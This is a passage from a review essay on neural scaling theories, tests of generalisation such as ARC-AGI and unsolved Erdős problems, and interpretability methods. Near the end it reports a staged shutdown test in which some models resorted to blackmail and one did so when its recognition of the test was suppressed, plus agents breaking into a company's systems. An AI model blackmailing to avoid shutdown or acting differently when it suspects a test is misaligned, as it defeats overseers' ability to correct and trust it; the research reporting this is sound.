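1. The network divides this *d*-dimensional space into small cells. If each cell has side *s*, it takes about *s*⁻ᵈ cells to fill the space, and the number of cells grows with the number of parameters *N*.
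2. Within each cell, the network approximates the right answer with a straight line or flat surface. The error is proportional to *s*².
3. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so to *s*⁴, which makes it proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*).

| Intrinsic dimension | Parameters needed to halve the cell size | Fall in loss from doubling the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 94% |
| 4 | 16 times | 50% |
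| 10 | 1,024 times | 24% |
| 53 | 9 × 10¹⁵ times | 5% |

The last row matches Kaplan's measurement for language models. The theory explains why that curve is so flat and why it stays straight for so long, since even a millionfold larger model has only slightly smaller cells. It predicts that the curve will end when only the inherent unpredictability of text is left, or when the data run out. The curve might end earlier if further improvement depends on directions in the data that mattered little for smaller models.

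Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and it fitted well. In a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, however, they measured a dimension of at least 90, while the scaling exponent implies 53. They had derived 4/*d* as a minimum for the exponent, so a dimension of 90 is consistent with their theory, but they say an exact match would have been more exciting. Their method of measuring dimension is also less reliable above about 20.

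Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, apply the same idea to data. With *D* training examples, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the dimension of the data. They found that merging image categories into broader ones did not change the exponent, while altering the images did, as expected if the geometry of the inputs matters most. But on standard image datasets, they call the link between exponent and dimension "less clear".

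If this theory is right, progress from scaling is smooth and easy to forecast, but very slow per unit of compute. A better architecture could speed up progress by finding a simpler description of the data. If the exponent rose from 0.08 to 0.10, that would mean *d* had fallen from 50 to 40, which is one possible explanation for the transformer's steeper curve.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, has long argued that deep learning is limited because it relies on interpolation. He thinks it fits a smooth surface through its training examples and can handle cases that lie close to them on that surface. More data widens the range of cases it can handle, but a truly new problem requires something else, such as a search for a program that solves it. On this account, a dangerous system that can handle novelty would require a new method.

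### Inside or outside the data

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that networks do not interpolate in the textbook sense, which is defined by the convex hull of the training data. For pins on a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting at a new point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting at one outside it is extrapolation. In high dimensions, nearly every new point falls outside. By a theorem they cite, the hull of points drawn uniformly at random from a *d*-dimensional ball will contain a new point only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them, which is around 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

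Balestriero and colleagues measured how often test pictures fall inside the convex hull of the training pictures, using image collections and a trained network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they used only ten of those numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with twenty numbers and 1% with thirty. Since networks do well on pictures outside the hull, the researchers conclude that being outside it is a poor guide to how a model will perform.

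The argument about convex hulls is correct, but Sharma and Kaplan's theory only needs new cases to be near old ones. If training points are spaced around a circle, any new point on the circle lies outside their hull, yet it may be very close to its neighbours, and a guess based on them will be good. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, supports this reading with the finding that most test cases do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, and that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than the hull does. Chollet's claim also still stands as a claim about distance, but that makes it harder to test, because there is no agreed measure of how far a problem is from everything on the web.

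### Skills in order of usefulness

In the interpolation theory, a model gets a little better at everything. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta. A network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used pieces first.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises how this produces a power law. If the *k*-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+*α*), a model that has learned the first *n* skills incurs loss only on text that needs the others, and summing over those skills gives a loss proportional to *n*^−*α*. When *α* is 1, a model with ten skills retains about 6% of its original loss, and one with a hundred retains 0.6%. When *α* is 0.076, as for language models, doubling the number of skills removes only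 5% of the remaining loss.

A model learns each skill suddenly, and its loss drops sharply on the text that needs that skill, but there are so many skills that average loss falls smoothly. The theory therefore explains how predictable loss and surprising abilities can come from the same training run. It also implies that the scale at which a dangerous skill arrives would depend on how often the training text calls for it. Compute alone wouldn't determine the date, and developers could hasten or delay it by changing the text. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills, so a larger model would eventually need new text as well.

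Evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data, then automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills and "tentatively" found that their frequencies roughly followed the predicted power law. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that many of the skills found this way don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent when some build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which the exponents for model size and training steps are equal, and reports that this is closer to published results.

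*What do Language Models Learn and When?* describes a 2023 theory by Arora and Goyal in which a fall in a model's loss improves both its individual skills and its ability to use several of them together. This matters for how dangerous a model could be because, if the theory holds, the model could combine skills that no training text had combined, and its abilities would grow faster than the number of its individual skills.

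### Theories that start from language

Michaud's theory assumes that how often skills are useful follows a power law, and newer work looks for the source of that power law in language. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) say that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of a modern language model trained on real text. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance and how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context. From these measurements they predict how fast loss falls with more data, with no adjustable constants, and they report a close match for models trained on two collections of text.

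*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from how vocabulary and unpredictable information grow with text length, but leaves open why language has this structure. A power law in the data may not be necessary, since the transformers in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* followed scaling laws on random walks whose correlations did not follow a power law.

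If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, developers can estimate the value of more text before buying it. Loss forecasts would then be safer to extend, although the theory doesn't cover models' abilities.

### Jagged intelligence

Gans (2026), an economist, asks in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* what interpolation means for someone who relies on a model. Gans imagines tasks along a line, where the model has the answers at randomly scattered points and interpolates between them. Its guesses get worse as the gaps between those points get longer.

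He compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a model's weak spots more often than an average over the gaps suggests. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer ones. Scaling likewise lowers the error everywhere but leaves its unevenness, relative to the average, unchanged.

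An article on the economics site Econlib discusses this model alongside Sutton's essay and concludes that more scaling alone is unlikely to lead to superintelligence. That conclusion doesn't follow from the model. If a span is unsafe above 6 metres, doubling the supports makes the whole bridge safe. In Gans's random version, when the average gap equals the longest tolerable one, 74% of tasks fall in gaps that are too long. With eight times as many known points, 0.3% do.

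Gans's tasks lie along one dimension, where eight times as many points make every gap eight times shorter. If language has 53 dimensions, as Sharma and Kaplan's formula implies, shrinking the gaps by the same factor would take vastly more points, and failures would last a long time. Gans also notes that real coverage is uneven, which would leave some regions hard even for very large models.

Jaggedness matters most to the risk argument where mistakes have serious consequences. In Gans's analysis, users tolerate more error when they can easily check an answer. Attackers can usually check and retry, so they may be able to do harm with a jagged model well before anyone would trust it to run a power station.

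### Observations that would separate the theories

All of these theories are consistent with a smoothly falling average loss, so more measurements of it won't distinguish between them. Splitting the loss by type of text would help, because the interpolation theory predicts a smooth curve for each type, while the skills theory predicts steps at different scales. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, which found that average loss had hidden sudden improvements on groups of examples. That result and Gu's experiment with invented biographies favour the skills theory.

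But sudden success can have a gradual cause. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that networks slowly built up internal features for a task before they abruptly mastered it. If large models learn dangerous skills the same way, only developers who could read a model's internal computations would see the early signs.

Gwern and Chollet make opposite predictions about how models perform on problems far from their training data. If a model has learned the rule for a kind of problem, it should do about as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones of equal difficulty. If it interpolates, its errors should grow steadily with distance from the training data, and a larger model's performance should still decline, only further out. Gans's model also implies that an interpolating model's worst errors should shrink only in step with its average error, while a model that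 had learned the rule should stop failing on that kind of problem altogether.

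## Tests on unfamiliar problems

Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out whether language models learn general rules or interpolate. They have changed the rules of familiar tasks, measured how much text a model can store, and given models problems with unpublished answers.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a basic assumption in each of eleven tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, predict the output of programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The method for solving each task stays the same. In base 9, for example, 35 + 46 is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over.

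GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums depended heavily on the base:

| Base | No examples, direct answer | Sixteen worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38% | 87% |
| 16 | 63% | 89% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74% to 25% on the Python task and from 88% to 54% on the chess task, where guessing would give 50%. It mostly understood the new rules, since it could name the next number in base 9 90% of the time. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. This suggests that its accuracy depended on how often the base appeared in its training data.

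The main objection is that an unfamiliar version may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues admit that nobody has an objective measure of difficulty, and they only hypothesise that people would cope given enough time. The last column is also evidence against pure recitation. Sixteen examples can't teach addition to a model that lacks it, so GPT-4 already had much of the skill and the examples helped it apply that skill, much as janus found with GPT-3 and French. Models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the changed ones, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

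In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, made gentler changes. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with two extra conditions, and others with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, but five of the last batch are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

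| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns rather than reason formally. Critics objected to the paper's statistics. The original score rests on only 100 questions, and a model that is right 93% of the time would score 96 or more on a set that size about one time in six. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop from new names and numbers is not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they defend their own.

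The irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, and chance can't explain a fall of 19 points or more. But it's unclear what the fall measures, because school problems rarely include a number that the pupil should ignore, and a pupil might also subtract the small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on problems with one extra condition, found that it got no better on problems with two, and suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning. Their own table gives reason to doubt that forecast, because o1-preview's accuracy barely fell when conditions were added.

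### How much text a model can store

A model could pass many tests by remembering the answers, so it helps to know how much it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences. Random data contain no general rule, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. As the researchers added data, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

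They then trained models on real text and compared each with a much larger model that had seen far more text. If the smaller model predicted a passage from its own training set better than the larger one did, they counted the difference as memorisation. Models memorised text until they reached their capacity. When trained on more text than that, they memorised individual passages less and began to learn reusable patterns.

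At this rate, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has room for about 29 billion bits. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. If a token takes two or three bits to record, the model could store roughly one token in a thousand.

Other measurements give different values for the constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in its own small models. By any of these figures, a large model can store only a small fraction of its training text word for word.

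This rules out the crudest version of the recall theory but not interpolation, because a model that interpolates also stores a compressed summary. A model could also have memorised a particular test despite a low average, because well-known questions appear on many web pages and a model can store the passages that occur most often in its training data.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

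Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), set off a public argument about models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It used four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take at least 1,023.

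The study compared models with and without written-out reasoning, allowing both the same amount of text and running 25 attempts at each setting. Reasoning did not help on easy puzzles but clearly helped on moderate ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model scored close to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room to write more. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not prevent the failures.

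In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen (2025) credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, he found an error in the grading of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, yet the graders marked models as failing those cases. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

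Lawsen's other argument, about length, is weaker. By his own count a move takes about ten tokens, so the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. He replies that models often cut long answers short, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

His program test also has a flaw, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have seen the program many times. The dispute mostly shows that knowing a procedure and carrying it out by hand are different abilities. Small error rates add up over thousands of moves, as in janus's 100-step example, so a model can fail at the full list even if it understands the puzzle. The distinction matters less for risk than either paper implies, since a model that can write and run a program doesn't have to work out each move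 itself.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to check his claim that high scores on ordinary exams reflect what a system has already learned, not how well it learns new skills. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The tests need no language or outside knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

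The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 3% in May 2025. By the end of that year, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a task by drafting solutions as programs and revising them repeatedly. In 2026 the best scores passed 90%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which the player gets a small turn-based game with no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. The paper reports that humans could solve every game, while the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

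In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, each from a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and handles its memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they write for themselves. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

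Press coverage often compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that Astra, with its reasoning switched off, scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. To a sceptic, this means that much of the headline result comes from the software around the model.

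The Standard score is the right one for comparing models with each other. It is less clearly right for comparing them with people, because people also remember earlier turns of a game without writing them down. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

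In its notes, Astra wrote out the games' mechanics as short symbolic rules and used them to plan sequences of moves, which looks more like working out a rule than matching the nearest example. But ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI", and explains that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

The low scores at release and the high scores later both need discounting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI" by design. If designers pick tasks that current models fail, a score near zero at release is weak evidence of how long the gap will last. After release, developers can train on public games of the same type, even though the games used for the official score are not public.

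### Mathematics without a published answer

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has answered. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. Each solution had to be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal.

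A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline library of papers up to 2022, and it must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bloom reviewed the formal wording of the problems that Epoch translated itself, and the checker confirms that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture. Of the five models in the first evaluation, GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 2 of the 68 conjectures.

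The low score depends partly on the budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by 29 October, many of them from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month. Astra's two solutions are therefore a fair measure of what a few hundred dollars buys on very hard problems, but a poor guide to what a developer can do with more.

OpenAI had made two smaller releases before October. In February it published attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that at least five of the attempts were probably correct, and that experts had rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, which was then unreleased, and said that each resolved or substantially advanced a long-standing problem.

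Experts who read the August paper closely were less enthusiastic than the first headlines. According to Scientific American, they found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing how many other major problems it tried without success. Epoch's fixed list avoids this difficulty because every failure counts.

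The October release contains 722 manuscripts by a model that OpenAI has still not released, according to its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, which make a gap in the reasoning very unlikely. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem that mathematicians care about, a caution that thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* raised about the August proofs. OpenAI warns of possible errors in the manuscripts without a Lean proof. The Next Web reported that these include a claimed proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and that this proof did not go through the usual procedure. The rejected First Proof attempt shows why such results should count only as claims until specialists have checked them.

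Even with that discount, the verified results are more than recall, though they may still be recombination. The ideas in two of the August results were already in print, but Quanta Magazine describes an earlier solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, people were using related techniques on other problems. Human mathematicians also make much of their progress by applying known tools to new problems, so being limited to recombination is less of a limitation than it sounds.

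### The interpolation theory as a forecast

People who thought that models interpolate between training examples expected them to stay weak on abstract, unfamiliar problems. That forecast has failed for language-model systems. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to above 90% in little more than a year, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months on the harness that favours no company. nost's 2021 expectation about abstract reasoning also failed, as did the suggestion in *GSM-Symbolic* that more data would not help.

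Chollet's more specific claim, that truly new problems require something like a search for a program, has held up better. The systems that made progress on ARC-AGI-2 often proposed solutions, tested them and revised them. Reinforcement learning and longer answers also contributed to the models' wider gains. This is consistent with the view that text prediction alone, however scaled up, would have stalled on such tasks. But the inference that the missing method was far off was wrong, since developers added it to existing models within a few years. The added methods also use a great deal of compute.

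The prediction that performance falls as problems become less familiar also stands, at least for the models that researchers have tested this way. The clearest evidence, from the tests with base-9 sums and irrelevant remarks, is about models from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra has the same problem. Performance on open-ended real-world problems remains mostly untested, because ARC-AGI-3 and Lean both have a definite criterion for success.

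The theory is also easy to defend against contrary results, because researchers have no agreed measure of distance from the training data. Whenever a model solves a problem, someone can say the problem must have been close to the data after all. The same reply fits any result, so it doesn't help predict which problems a model will solve.

### Whether recombination is enough to be dangerous

Some of the harms in the risk case require only recombining known techniques. An attacker who chains such techniques against a neglected server needs no original idea, and can check each step and retry. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it made no difference to the company whether they understood computer security deeply or were combining familiar tricks.

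Originality matters more where trials are slow or expensive. Designing a new pathogen takes laboratory experiments, and losing control of an AI system that outthinks its operators is a worry only if such systems can go well beyond what people already know. Evidence from mathematics bears on this only indirectly, because a proof checker gives results quickly and at little cost, while a biologist may wait weeks for a result that is hard to interpret. So if current methods only recombine existing ideas, that considerably weakens the case for imminent superintelligence but has much less effect on the case for imminent misuse.

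Poor scores on unfamiliar tests also give little reassurance. At its low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 98.0% in OpenAI's adapter. A safety tester who used only the plainer set-up could report that a model lacked a dangerous ability, and someone with better software could then bring that ability out.

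## Grown rather than designed: what studies of network internals show

Someone who could read a model's internal computations would not have to rely on tests to find out what it can do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can read them well enough, because developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. They contrast these systems with Deep Blue, whose engineers knew what every number meant. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the engineers could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change Deep Blue's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare interpretability researchers to biochemists who think a certain protein may have something to do with Parkinson's disease. They believe the field has less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure.

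The contrast holds for Deep Blue's parts but overstates how well its builders understood the whole machine. They knew what each of its 8,000 features measured, yet they couldn't foresee its moves without running it, and they discovered many of its weaknesses by watching it play. When it played badly, however, they could work out which feature was wrong or missing and change it, something developers of language models usually can't do.

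### Four kinds of knowledge

Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, has mixed feelings about the metaphor. It conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but it leaves out which things they don't understand. A developer might know four things about a new model:

| What a developer might know | State of knowledge for a new large model |
|---|---|
| The training procedure | Nearly complete, including the data, the objective and every final weight |
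| The loss to expect | A close forecast, if the run extends a family of models that the developer has measured |
| The mechanisms inside | A few, which researchers find after training |
| The goals and dispositions that result | Only what tests of behaviour happen to show |

A reviewer once objected to one of Trott's manuscripts on the grounds that researchers already know how language models work. Researchers do know the training procedure and the arithmetic that turns a text into a prediction. Trott illustrates what they don't know with an imagined machine of cogs and levers, which engineers adjust until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes. The engineers then find that the machine has also learned to drive. They know every cog and how they adjusted it, but they don't know why the machine learned to drive or which cogs steer it.

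Developers can't choose a model's goals just by forecasting its loss accurately or knowing its training procedure. Training can leave a model with drives that nobody intended. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such drives are partly why some models flatter their users, since training often rewarded flattery.

"Grown, not crafted" accurately describes a network's mechanisms and dispositions, but it is misleading if it suggests that developers know as little about the training procedure or the expected loss as they do about these.

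### Whether size causes the opacity

People often explain the opacity by the number of parameters, but tiny networks are hard to read too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer with a single layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A programmer can do this in one line. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle, and to combine the angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

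cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, so adding 113 to a number gives the same angle. The network then gives the highest score to the answer *c* for which cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) is largest. For 100 + 20, *c* = 7 gives *a* + *b* − *c* = 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. Nobody had programmed this method into the network, and Nanda and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the weights. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes in the set-up led networks to learn a different procedure for the same task.

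Learning is therefore enough to make even a small system hard to read, but size alone is not. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and probably no single person understands all of it, but somebody wrote each part for a reason and can often explain it.

Larger models take more work to understand. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and that larger ones are more complicated. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models that contain many groups of components doing exactly the same thing. In some cases, when researchers switched off one part, other parts took over its function. This makes experiments hard to interpret, because removing a component may change nothing even if the model was using it. Models also sometimes use different procedures for slightly different versions of one task, so an explanation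 of one version may not apply to another.

Larger models also help researchers study network internals. Anthropic uses AI systems to label the concepts its researchers find, because there are millions of them, too many for a human team.

The risk argument's claim that models are opaque doesn't depend on the scaling hypothesis. If scaling stopped tomorrow, existing models would be just as hard to interpret, but researchers would have more time to study them.

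### Finding concepts

Models are hard to read neuron by neuron because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts that rarely occur together. Training might represent the first concept as the activity (1, 0), the second as (−0.5, 0.87) and the third as (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows at equal angles. Each pattern is distinct, but the first neuron's activity alone can't distinguish the second concept from the third, because it is −0.5 for both.

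A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It learns to rebuild a layer's activity by adding together a few patterns from a dictionary of perhaps millions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each pattern, or feature, and try to name it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for genres of music that express discontent. If the model has a billion concepts, 30 million is about 3% of them. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

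The research lab Transluce used a related method to correct Llama 3.1 8B when it answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce found that some of the strongest activity came from parts of the network associated with the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration, but he notes that such a bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

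Sparse autoencoders have since disappointed many researchers. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced part of the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. On the GPT-3 formula, that is only about 12% more loss, but ten times the compute is a large step in ability, so whatever the dictionary leaves out matters a great deal.

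In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a single weighted sum of a layer's activity detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, which are much more complex. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) notes that adding a chosen pattern to the model's activity also worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was in a test.

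### Tracing one answer

A list of the concepts in a model doesn't show how the model uses them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, try to trace the steps behind particular answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a replacement model, whose 30 million features approximately reproduce what the original's neurons do. For each prompt they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others on the way to the answer. Since the graph describes the replacement, they test it by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

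The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas activity with California's, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

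"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were already active. This happened in about half of the poems examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the replacement model, an interpretable approximation used to study it, may have missed the planning.

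Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then they capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their graphs include terms for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret these terms. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to one word over another. The 2025 work shows that some mechanisms can be traced, but it is far from explaining a model's behaviour over hours of work on a computer.

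### Words that a model doesn't write

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the model's later output. On a single prompt, this effect depends too much on the context, so they averaged it over a thousand prompts. Leaving out one rescaling step, the method is:

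word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the layer's activity, *J* is the table of averaged effects, and *W* is the model's table that converts its final activity into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words form a readable list.

Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the list but not in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment they replaced "France" with "China", and this one change altered Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

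This activity holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of Claude's total activity. When the researchers removed it, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. The result is encouraging for efforts to understand large models because, if it holds for other models, researchers may be able to learn a lot about deliberate reasoning from a small part of the network.

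In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. It never resorted to blackmail, although some earlier models did. But the method's list contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A good result on a safety test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test.

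Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and their replies appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda's reply is the most useful on reliability. He replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and considered a simpler explanation for the multi-step results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might add a general "Frenchness" to the idea of a capital without identifying France. In that case, changing "France" and changing "Paris" should have about the same effect. In the middle layers of Claude, changing the intermediate word, such as "France", was significantly more effective than changing the answer, which counts against the simpler explanation. On some prompts in Qwen, however, the two were about equally effective.

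Nanda expects auditors to use the method to generate ideas about odd behaviour. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, he expects many false positives, and he says that "basically no existing interpretability technique" is that reliable. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it doesn't show how the model computed them.

### Full understanding or useful tools

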